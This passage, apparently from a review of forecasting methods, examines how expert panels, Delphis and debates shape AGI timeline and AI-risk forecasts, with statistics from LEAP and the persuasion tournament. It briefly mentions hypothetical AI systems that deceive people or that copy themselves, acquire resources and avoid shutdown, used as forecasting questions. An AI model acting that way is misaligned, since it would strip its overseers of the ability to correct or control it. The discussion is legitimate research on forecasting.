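Scheduling paired conversations is appealing because information can reach the whole group without anyone being at the centre. After one round, each person in a group of sixteen can know what two people knew at the start, after two rounds what four knew, and after four rounds what all sixteen knew. This only works fully if people pass on everything they have heard, including from earlier partners, which is a lot to ask.

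Burton and colleagues tested the algorithms on 704 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and arranged in 44 networks. In January 2021 the participants forecast ten events a few weeks away, such as whether bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on 8 February. In each of four rounds they saw the forecasts and short written reasons of the people they were linked to, and could revise their own. In a control condition, the links stayed the same throughout.

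In the preregistered analysis, none of the algorithms made a significant difference to final accuracy. The researchers also measured how much each group's error changed after contact, in an analysis they had not preregistered. Contact slightly increased error in the control networks and slightly reduced it in the polarise networks. This difference only just reached significance (P = 0.044) and disappeared when they used absolute instead of squared error.

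The participants may have had little useful information to share. After contact, the control networks had an average squared error of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. An algorithm can select which reasons reach which people, but the participants have to supply good ones. Burton and colleagues therefore suggest trying the method on people who know more about the subject, and AI experts would qualify.

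The choice of algorithm would still depend on the first estimates. In simulations where most people had some grounds for the right answer, mean-extreme helped and polarise hurt. When everybody started with a strong bias against the truth, mean-extreme often hurt and polarise sometimes helped a little. Polarise is risky on a panel where one expert gives a very late date for AGI, because it stops that expert from revising the date and shows it to people whose estimates were near the middle.

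Burton and colleagues also ran simulations that started from real answers to the 54 estimation questions that Almaatouq and colleagues had analysed. Mean-extreme gave the most accurate result on 31 questions and polarise on 15. But mean-extreme's average squared error over all the questions was 0.017, compared with 0.016 for networks with fixed links, so an organiser worried about large mistakes would have gained nothing from using it.

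## Surveys and Delphi panels of AI experts

Organisers usually collect forecasts from AI experts separately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the first survey to question the same AI experts month after month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years.

### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of a monthly forecasting survey. In each wave, panellists answer five or six questions, which come with background figures and written rules for deciding the outcome. In total, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.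 Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The institute invited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, but those who accepted differed from the full group invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, the main results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion, so if people who expect AGI soon are too busy to fill in surveys, the panel's dates will be too late.

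LEAP panellists forecast alone, but the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results, so they can see each other's forecasts before the next wave. Over several waves, this makes LEAP a very slow numeric exchange. In the first wave, and again nine months later, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the mean among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Perhaps the superforecasters saw the experts' figures and moved towards them, or perhaps nine months of AI progress persuaded everybody and the superforecasters had further to go. The institute can't tell which explanation is right because it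 had no comparison group that couldn't see the earlier results.

### When the panel expects AGI

In the April and May 2026 wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

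The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI this century, and the experts' median year was 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047. Both years are conditional on recognition this century, so the unconditional median dates are later.

The institute also reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it happens. Each expert gave three years, one for each probability level, and the institute took the median at each level. The range from 2039 to 2065 therefore describes how unsure a typical expert is, and the 2039 figure does not mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by then. The range could be the same whether the experts all gave identical answers or gave central dates from 2030 to 2090.

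The institute's summary gives no figure for the spread between experts, but the earlier waves offer a guide. One question concerned the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, with quartiles of 9% and 28%. The experts also disagreed with each other: the middle half of their central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. Murphy and colleagues combined both kinds of spread by mixing every expert's probability distribution into one, whose middle half ran from about 7% to 35%. They then separated the two sources with a standard identity:

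total variance = average variance within experts' forecasts + variance between experts' mean forecasts

Across all questions where experts gave a range, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If the same is true of AGI dates, the combined distribution should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's, and its middle half would span about 37 years instead of 26. This is a rough guess, because experts may disagree more about AGI than about working hours.

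An organiser deciding whether to let these experts discuss their forecasts would need each expert's predicted date for AGI, because φ can't be calculated for either an early or a late arrival without those dates.

### Letting the panel decide

Because no agreed test for AGI exists, the institute plans to settle the question by a vote. Precise written criteria can exclude events that a question was meant to cover. In a later wave, the institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. A panel voting on whether a government had "restricted an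 AI release" might well have counted it.

The drawback of a vote is that experts must forecast each other's opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks most experts will take three years to accept that it has arrived should answer 2048. A vote in 2050 also requires a panel in 2050, long after the institute's three-year commitment ends.

LEAP's first wave shows how confusing such questions can be. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that this is a different claim.

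Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20%. The expected share of the panel is then

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The institute scores this question by squared error, so the expert should answer 35%. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Readers of the report wanted to know a different number, 25%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too, since the text was three and a half pages long. The institute has corrected the wording in its report and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

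The institute's researchers defended the format by arguing that they need questions they can score, and that a stubborn expert's forecast of what other experts will say is useful in its own right. Both points are reasonable, but titotal replies that a single number can't separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel, and recommends also asking directly about progress, which an organiser can easily do.

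A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the "slow" description included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher by the end of 2030, so an expert who expected less progress had no suitable option.

The AGI question is simpler because experts estimate the chance of a majority rather than the size of a vote. An expert who trusts the panel to recognise AGI promptly would give nearly the same answer if asked about AGI itself. But the institute's summary describes AGI in two ways. The main text uses the definition above, while a footnote refers to a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Experts who had the footnote's version in mind would probably give a later date.

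The framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people. A badly worded question could easily reduce accuracy by more than the best format would improve it.

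### How the forecasts have fared

LEAP's short-range questions give some idea of its accuracy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The table shows the median forecasts.

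| | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which a model reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months to go. The record had just doubled in a single step, so the experts' forecast was almost certainly too low. The date they forecast for an eight-hour horizon also looks late, since reaching it would take fewer than one and a half more doublings.

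The panel also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

These misses are all in the same direction, which suggests a shared error that averaging would not remove. If the panel's AGI dates contain the same error, AGI will arrive before 2050, and any contact between the experts that moved their dates earlier would help. But AI may improve faster on benchmarks than in ordinary work, and the institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation and includes a limit on cost. An organiser therefore can't simply subtract the error on mathematics from a date for AGI.

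LEAP's next two waves covered other subjects, first the risks of AI and then its benefits, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes.

### A Delphi on the risks of AI

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 experts from 37 countries through a three-round Delphi. It concerned the harm AI might do by 2030, not the date of AGI, but it shows how the method works with a large panel of AI experts:

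1. The experts rated the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, and could give reasons.
2. They saw histograms of everyone's ratings and read the anonymous comments, along with summaries of them. They could then revise their ratings.
3. They did the same again with the second-round results.

For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments take no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

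Keeping experts through three rounds is hard, but 214 of the 272 (79%) completed them all. They also seem to have read each other's comments, and two made points they could not have made in a numeric exchange. One complained that other experts had overlooked how often users deliberately provoke AI systems into producing toxic content. Another was surprised that more of them hadn't rated arts and recreation as highly exposed to it.

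Forecasts about AI timelines also circulated, although nobody had asked for them. Saeri and colleagues reproduce a language model's summary of comments on the risk that AI systems will pursue their own goals. It mentions one expert's view that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own. LEAP's median expert expected a horizon of only eight hours by then, though at a stated success rate of 80%. Such a summary can put one person's forecast in front of everyone who rates that risk, so whoever writes it can give some experts more influence than others, even in an anonymous Delphi.

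Saeri and colleagues have published their data, but they don't report how far the ratings moved between rounds or how much their spread narrowed. Those figures alone wouldn't show how much the feedback changed experts' minds. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. The spread could also have narrowed without anyone changing their mind if the 58 people who dropped out had unusual views. And since no group answered three times without feedback, nobody can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of reconsidering.

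After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They agreed more about who was vulnerable, at least in extreme cases. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of the median and most were equal to the median. Of the combinations of risk and group that the experts rated "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable".

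The Delphi experts' probabilities look high beside LEAP's. In LEAP's wave on risks, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the chance of such an event coming by 2031, if it happens, at one in four. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was far higher.

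The feedback may have contributed to this gap, but there are simpler explanations. The Delphi's definition included damage that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. Its panel also consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. The choice of panellists may affect a panel's forecasts more than the feedback they see.

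### Earlier Delphis on AI

Delphi forecasts of machine intelligence go back to Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, whose panel predicted far too early a date for a machine that could do well on IQ tests. In 2025, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI's future.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi to identify what AI forecasters should study, rather than to estimate dates. The experts answered four open questions, discussed a summary of the replies, and then rated each suggested question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. One of their priorities was how to check forecasts before the outcome is known. The difficulty of doing this remains the main obstacle to comparing formats for AGI forecasts.

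Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts; 15 took part and 12 finished. In a group of 12, one expert changing a rating from 1 to 5 moves the average by a third of a point, which could easily reorder a list of priorities.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to forecast alone, exchange numbers or talk. Comparing Metaculus forecasts with those of LEAP's experts shows almost nothing about the effect of contact between forecasters, because the two groups are made up of different people who answered differently worded questions. In February 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2033 on Metaculus, where people can see the community's forecast and comment on it. A few months later, LEAP's experts, who answered separately, gave 2050.

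Contact between experts might not bring such forecasts together. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If they disagree about how to interpret evidence they all have, exchanging facts won't settle much. Tournaments in which AI experts debate sceptical forecasters are a harder test of whether contact helps.

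LEAP would be a good place to run the missing experiment. If 240 of its experts took part, the institute could form thirty groups of eight and assign ten groups to each format. With five short-range questions per wave, each format would get fifty trials a month, compared with a hundred in all of Becker and colleagues' experiment. After a year, the institute would have results from experts on about sixty questions instead of ten.

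## Structured debates among AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought AI experts and more sceptical forecasters together to try to change one another's minds, first for four months and then for eight weeks. Few participants changed their views much either time.

### The persuasion tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages:

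1. Everyone submitted private forecasts.
2. Superforecasters joined groups of superforecasters, and experts joined groups of experts. After discussing the questions, they could revise.
3. The institute merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Everyone saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups and could revise one last time.

This is essentially estimate-talk-estimate with extra rounds. But all participants went through the same stages in the same order, and no comparison group spent the four months forecasting alone.

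Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Forecasts for dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for later dates the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters scored higher, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for learning what the other group thinks, without rewarding them for agreeing with it.

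### When the tournament expected AGI

Two of the questions concerned AI timelines. One was when a single, publicly known system would be able to keep judges from identifying it as a machine for two hours, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The other was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The table shows the median answers Hadshar reports.

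| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the four-skill system | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and only five the second, so each median in the lower right of the table is one person's answer.

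After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13%, compared with 20.5% for Bostrom's verdict by 2050. The new definition may not explain the whole drop, because many of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had not answered the Bostrom question, and the survey offered no prizes and involved no discussion. Still, an organiser who compared the two figures without reading the questions would conclude that superforecasters had become much more sceptical around the time ChatGPT was released.

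### Four months of argument

The two camps disagreed most about the risk of human extinction from AI. By the end, the median superforecaster put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Avital Morris, also writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that its researchers had expected debate to bring the camps together. Participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

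The camps did change their forecasts on some other questions. Experts initially forecast much higher spending on the largest AI training experiment than superforecasters did. After discussion, experts lowered their forecasts and superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Spending then exceeded the forecasts, so the discussion appears to have moved the experts in the wrong direction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider why extinction forecasts did not converge, as they should have if ideal reasoners had exchanged all their evidence. One possible explanation is that people mostly look for support for what they already believe, especially when it will be decades before anyone can prove them wrong. As evidence for this explanation, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long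 run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

That pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Two people can honestly agree about what AI will do by 2030 but disagree about whether very capable AI would be dangerous. Their forecasts would then diverge only in the long run.

There are also more mundane explanations. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. This participant had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared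 with 19% of the superforecasters. With that much dropout, a change in the experts' median could be due to attrition as much as persuasion.

### Who should have listened to whom

If one camp was closer to the truth, the other camp's refusal to change its forecasts made the combined forecast worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Four of the results concern AI. Three are tests of language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each camp had given to what happened.

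| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. Discussion that moved the superforecasters towards the experts would therefore have made the superforecasters' predictions more accurate.

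Deferring to the experts would not have helped much, though. Averaging the two camps' probabilities for Olympiad gold, with each camp counted as one forecaster, gives about 5.5% and a Brier score of 1.79, where 2 is the worst possible. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' view completely, the average would have risen to 8.6% and the score would have improved only to 1.67. Most of the error was common to both camps, so deference within the panel could not have removed it.

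On climate technology, the experts should have moved towards the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant, so giving one camp more influence on every subject would have done little to improve accuracy.

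Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing one camp's forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

The gain from taking the median shows the value of aggregation, which requires no discussion. The institute's summary compares camps and ways of combining forecasts, but it does not compare accuracy before and after discussion, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a format. Researchers can make that comparison because the tournament collected forecasts at every stage, but they would still need to separate the effect of debate from that of four months of news.

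Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions that have been checked had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so these results don't show which camp is right about the long run either.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

When the tournament results came out, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. The institute had already run a more concentrated debate in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

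*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven people. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had only domain experts. For eight weeks, they read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

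A concerned group and a sceptical group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even this small movement overstates how much the participants persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had started to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Those three could have made the same revision without talking to a sceptic.

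Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, but 80 is already far more than most expert panels could ask of their members.

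A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project concluded that the arguments are probably not good enough if they fail to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records. This inference would be stronger if the superforecasters' records had included AI. In the tournament, the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on all four AI results. But the experts' better forecasts of test scores don't show that they are right about extinction, which depends on much more than how capable AI becomes.

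Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures reflect participants' impressions rather than measured changes. Scientists can also run a new experiment together, whereas the AI debaters mostly had to argue over existing evidence.

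### Which side moved

The two camps changed their forecasts by similar proportions. The concerned group's probability fell by a fifth, from 25% to 20%, and the other camp's rose by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the concerned group moved far more, by 5 points compared with 0.02.

How much the aggregate moved depends on how the two camps' medians are averaged. Their ordinary mean fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, which looks like a win for the sceptics, but their geometric mean barely changed, going from 1.58% to 1.55%. An organiser who doesn't choose between the two before the debate risks picking whichever makes the debate look more productive.

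The camps remained far apart on either scale. The concerned camp's median was 250 times the sceptical camp's at the start and 167 times at the end.

In DeGroot's model, such a panel consists of two clusters whose members give nearly all their weight to themselves and their own side. Rosenberg and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. The researchers think participants would mainly take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they might also simply defer to their friends.

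DeGroot's model predicts that even weakly connected clusters will eventually agree, but it could take a long time. The debate closed about 7% of the gap between the medians on a logarithmic scale. If influence caused all of that narrowing, and each further eight weeks closed another 7% of the remaining gap, the camps would need more than four years of continuous debate to come within a factor of two of each other. If people also keep returning to their first estimates, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the camps might never come that close.

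### When nobody revises

If no expert revises their forecast, the mean and median stay the same, whether the experts talk, exchange numbers or have no contact. The value of φ then makes no difference, because it only predicts the likely direction of a revision.

The effect fades quickly as ω falls. In the earlier panel of seven, the mean forecast was 20 years. If the expert who said 4 is central, the mean falls to 14.7 when ω is 1/3, but only to 19.7 when ω is 0.02. An organiser who expects such a small change has little reason to spend much effort working out whether φ is high or low.

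AGI dates might be easier to shift than extinction forecasts. The institute recruited the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly about catastrophe, but both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Whether a panel on AI timelines contains two camps may depend on which milestone the organiser chooses.

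The tournament doesn't show how reluctant forecasters are to change their AGI dates. Hadshar's AGI forecasts are final medians, so forecasters could have revised their answers a lot or not at all.

### Finding the question that divides the camps

Even if a debate doesn't change the forecasts, it can show the organiser what would. Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would alter their views about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate question on its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own belief, and its value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should change the disagreement between two people.

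To calculate either, the organiser needs three numbers from each participant: the probability of the crux, and their forecast for the main question if the crux happens and if it doesn't. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and the crux a 20% chance. The participant would drop to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The numbers have to be consistent with the current forecast, and they are:

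0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The answer to a question can change two experts' forecasts substantially without bringing them closer on average. Suppose one expert gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and another gives it 10%, and both think there is an even chance that AI will run a small company unaided by 2028. They would move to 80% and 15% if it does, and to 40% and 5% if it doesn't. The gap between them, now 50 points, would become 65 or 35, which still averages 50.

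Suppose they disagree about the company as well. The first expert thinks it 80% likely, and would move to a forecast of 70% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The second thinks it 10% likely, and would move to 55% or 5%. These numbers are consistent with both experts' current forecasts, but the gap between them shrinks to 15 points whatever happens. Two people can expect a crux to reduce their disagreement only if they disagree about how likely the crux is, because whichever of them is surprised will then have to change their forecast a lot.

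The tournament's short-range questions did little to settle the larger dispute, partly because, as Morris notes, experts and superforecasters often gave similar answers to them. If both groups expect the same thing by 2030, seeing it happen doesn't favour either side.

The adversarial collaboration found only slightly better questions. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their forecast would still be far below the concerned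 group's. If METR found no such abilities, the concerned group would become less worried.

The two camps were also uncertain about different things. Concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics cared more about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, was not a strong crux for either group. It could well be a crux for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which depend more directly on capabilities than the risk of catastrophe does.

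An organiser of a timelines panel could therefore use the discussion to collect possible cruxes, then ask each expert privately for the three numbers. Experts can give those numbers without talking to each other, but they are unlikely to know which questions to ask until they hear why the others disagree.

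## How skewed forecasts change the prediction

Even when experts are willing to revise, the φ rule predicts only whether discussion will improve the mean of their forecasts. A panel on AGI can give dates or probabilities, and the organiser can report a mean, a median or an average of logarithms. Forecasts of AGI dates are skewed enough that these choices can reverse the rule's prediction.

### The shape of AI date forecasts

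Three surveys show how experts' dates are distributed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the answers of 170 people they surveyed in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, half the respondents answered a similar question about AI that could do every task. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) summarises their raw replies. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. The table gives the time from each survey to the 50% date.

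| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 27 years | 68 years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 20 years | 1,310 years |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 7 years | 8 years |

The mean is later than the median each time. Müller and Bostrom point out that nobody can give a date much earlier than everyone else's, because a forecast date can't be earlier than the present, but their form accepted any year up to 5000.

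The 2023 mean is implausibly high, and very few respondents may have caused this. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,714 researchers forecast this milestone, so roughly 860 would have answered in this form. In a group that size, one reply of 1.1 million years would raise the mean from about 30 years to 1,310.

The rest of the 2023 answers are more orderly. The 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50, so the ratio of the median to the 15th percentile was about the same as the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median. A log-normal distribution with that spread has a σ of about 0.95 and a mean of 31 years, and about 68% of its estimates are below the mean. The seven experts from the earlier example, who said 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 30 and 68 years, have about the same spread, and five of them (71%) are below their mean of 20.

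The safety leaders agreed much more closely. The middle half of their dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which implies a σ of about 0.5 and about 60% of estimates below the mean. One commenter on the survey objected that the organisers had chosen people who already thought alike. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that organisers could predict the shape of a group's estimates from earlier tasks of the same kind. For AGI dates, organisers could safely predict the direction of the skew, but its size seems to depend on whom they invite.

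### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

φ depends only on how experts' estimates differ from each other. Each expert is also uncertain, and that uncertainty has its own long tail. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2022, 2040 and 2075, so the typical respondent's later interval was almost twice as long as the earlier one.

One forecaster's uncertainty can span far more years than the disagreement among many forecasters. All 59 safety leaders gave 50% dates between 2027 and 2045. A commenter compared this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose 10% date for superintelligence was 2027 and whose 90% date was 2195. But if all seven members of a panel held Kokotajlo's forecast, they would have no disagreement, and discussion could not move the panel's mean, however unsure each member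 was.

A skewed personal forecast also gives an expert several dates to choose from. The most likely single year usually comes before the 50% year, which comes before the mean. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for exaggerating how far the group's members had changed their minds by comparing its old most likely year with its newer 50% dates. Some of the skew between experts may likewise come from asking them only "when?" without specifying which of these dates to give.

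### The rule needs part of the answer

Most members of a right-skewed panel are below its mean, so, as with the seven experts, φ favours discussion only if AGI arrives before the mean date. An organiser who is unsure can put a probability, p, on that. With φ at either 5/7 or 2/7, and leaving aside the risk of overshooting, the chance that discussion improves the seven experts' mean is then

p × 5/7 + (1 − p) × 2/7

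This is exactly 50% when p is 50%, but only 59% when p is 70% and 67% when p is 90%, so even a confident organiser gets fairly weak advice.

The track record of recent AI forecasts gives some reason to set p above 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The panel's forecasts also hint at a higher p, since five of the seven experts think AGI is more likely than not within 20 years. But the same five-to-two split produces φ, so relying on it assumes that the majority is right.

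An organiser who believes that the mean is too late would do better to report the median of the first estimates than to hold a discussion. The median is 10 years, whereas discussion leaves the mean at 20 on average if influence is random. Reporting the median also avoids the risk that the expert who said 68 will dominate the meeting.

An "improvement" can mean very little when the first average is as bad as the one in the 2023 survey. If a discussion moved those researchers a third of the way towards somebody who said 20 years, their mean would fall from 1,310 years to 880. Becker and colleagues' method would count that as a success for discussion if AGI arrived at any time in the next thousand years.

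### Dates and probabilities can give opposite advice

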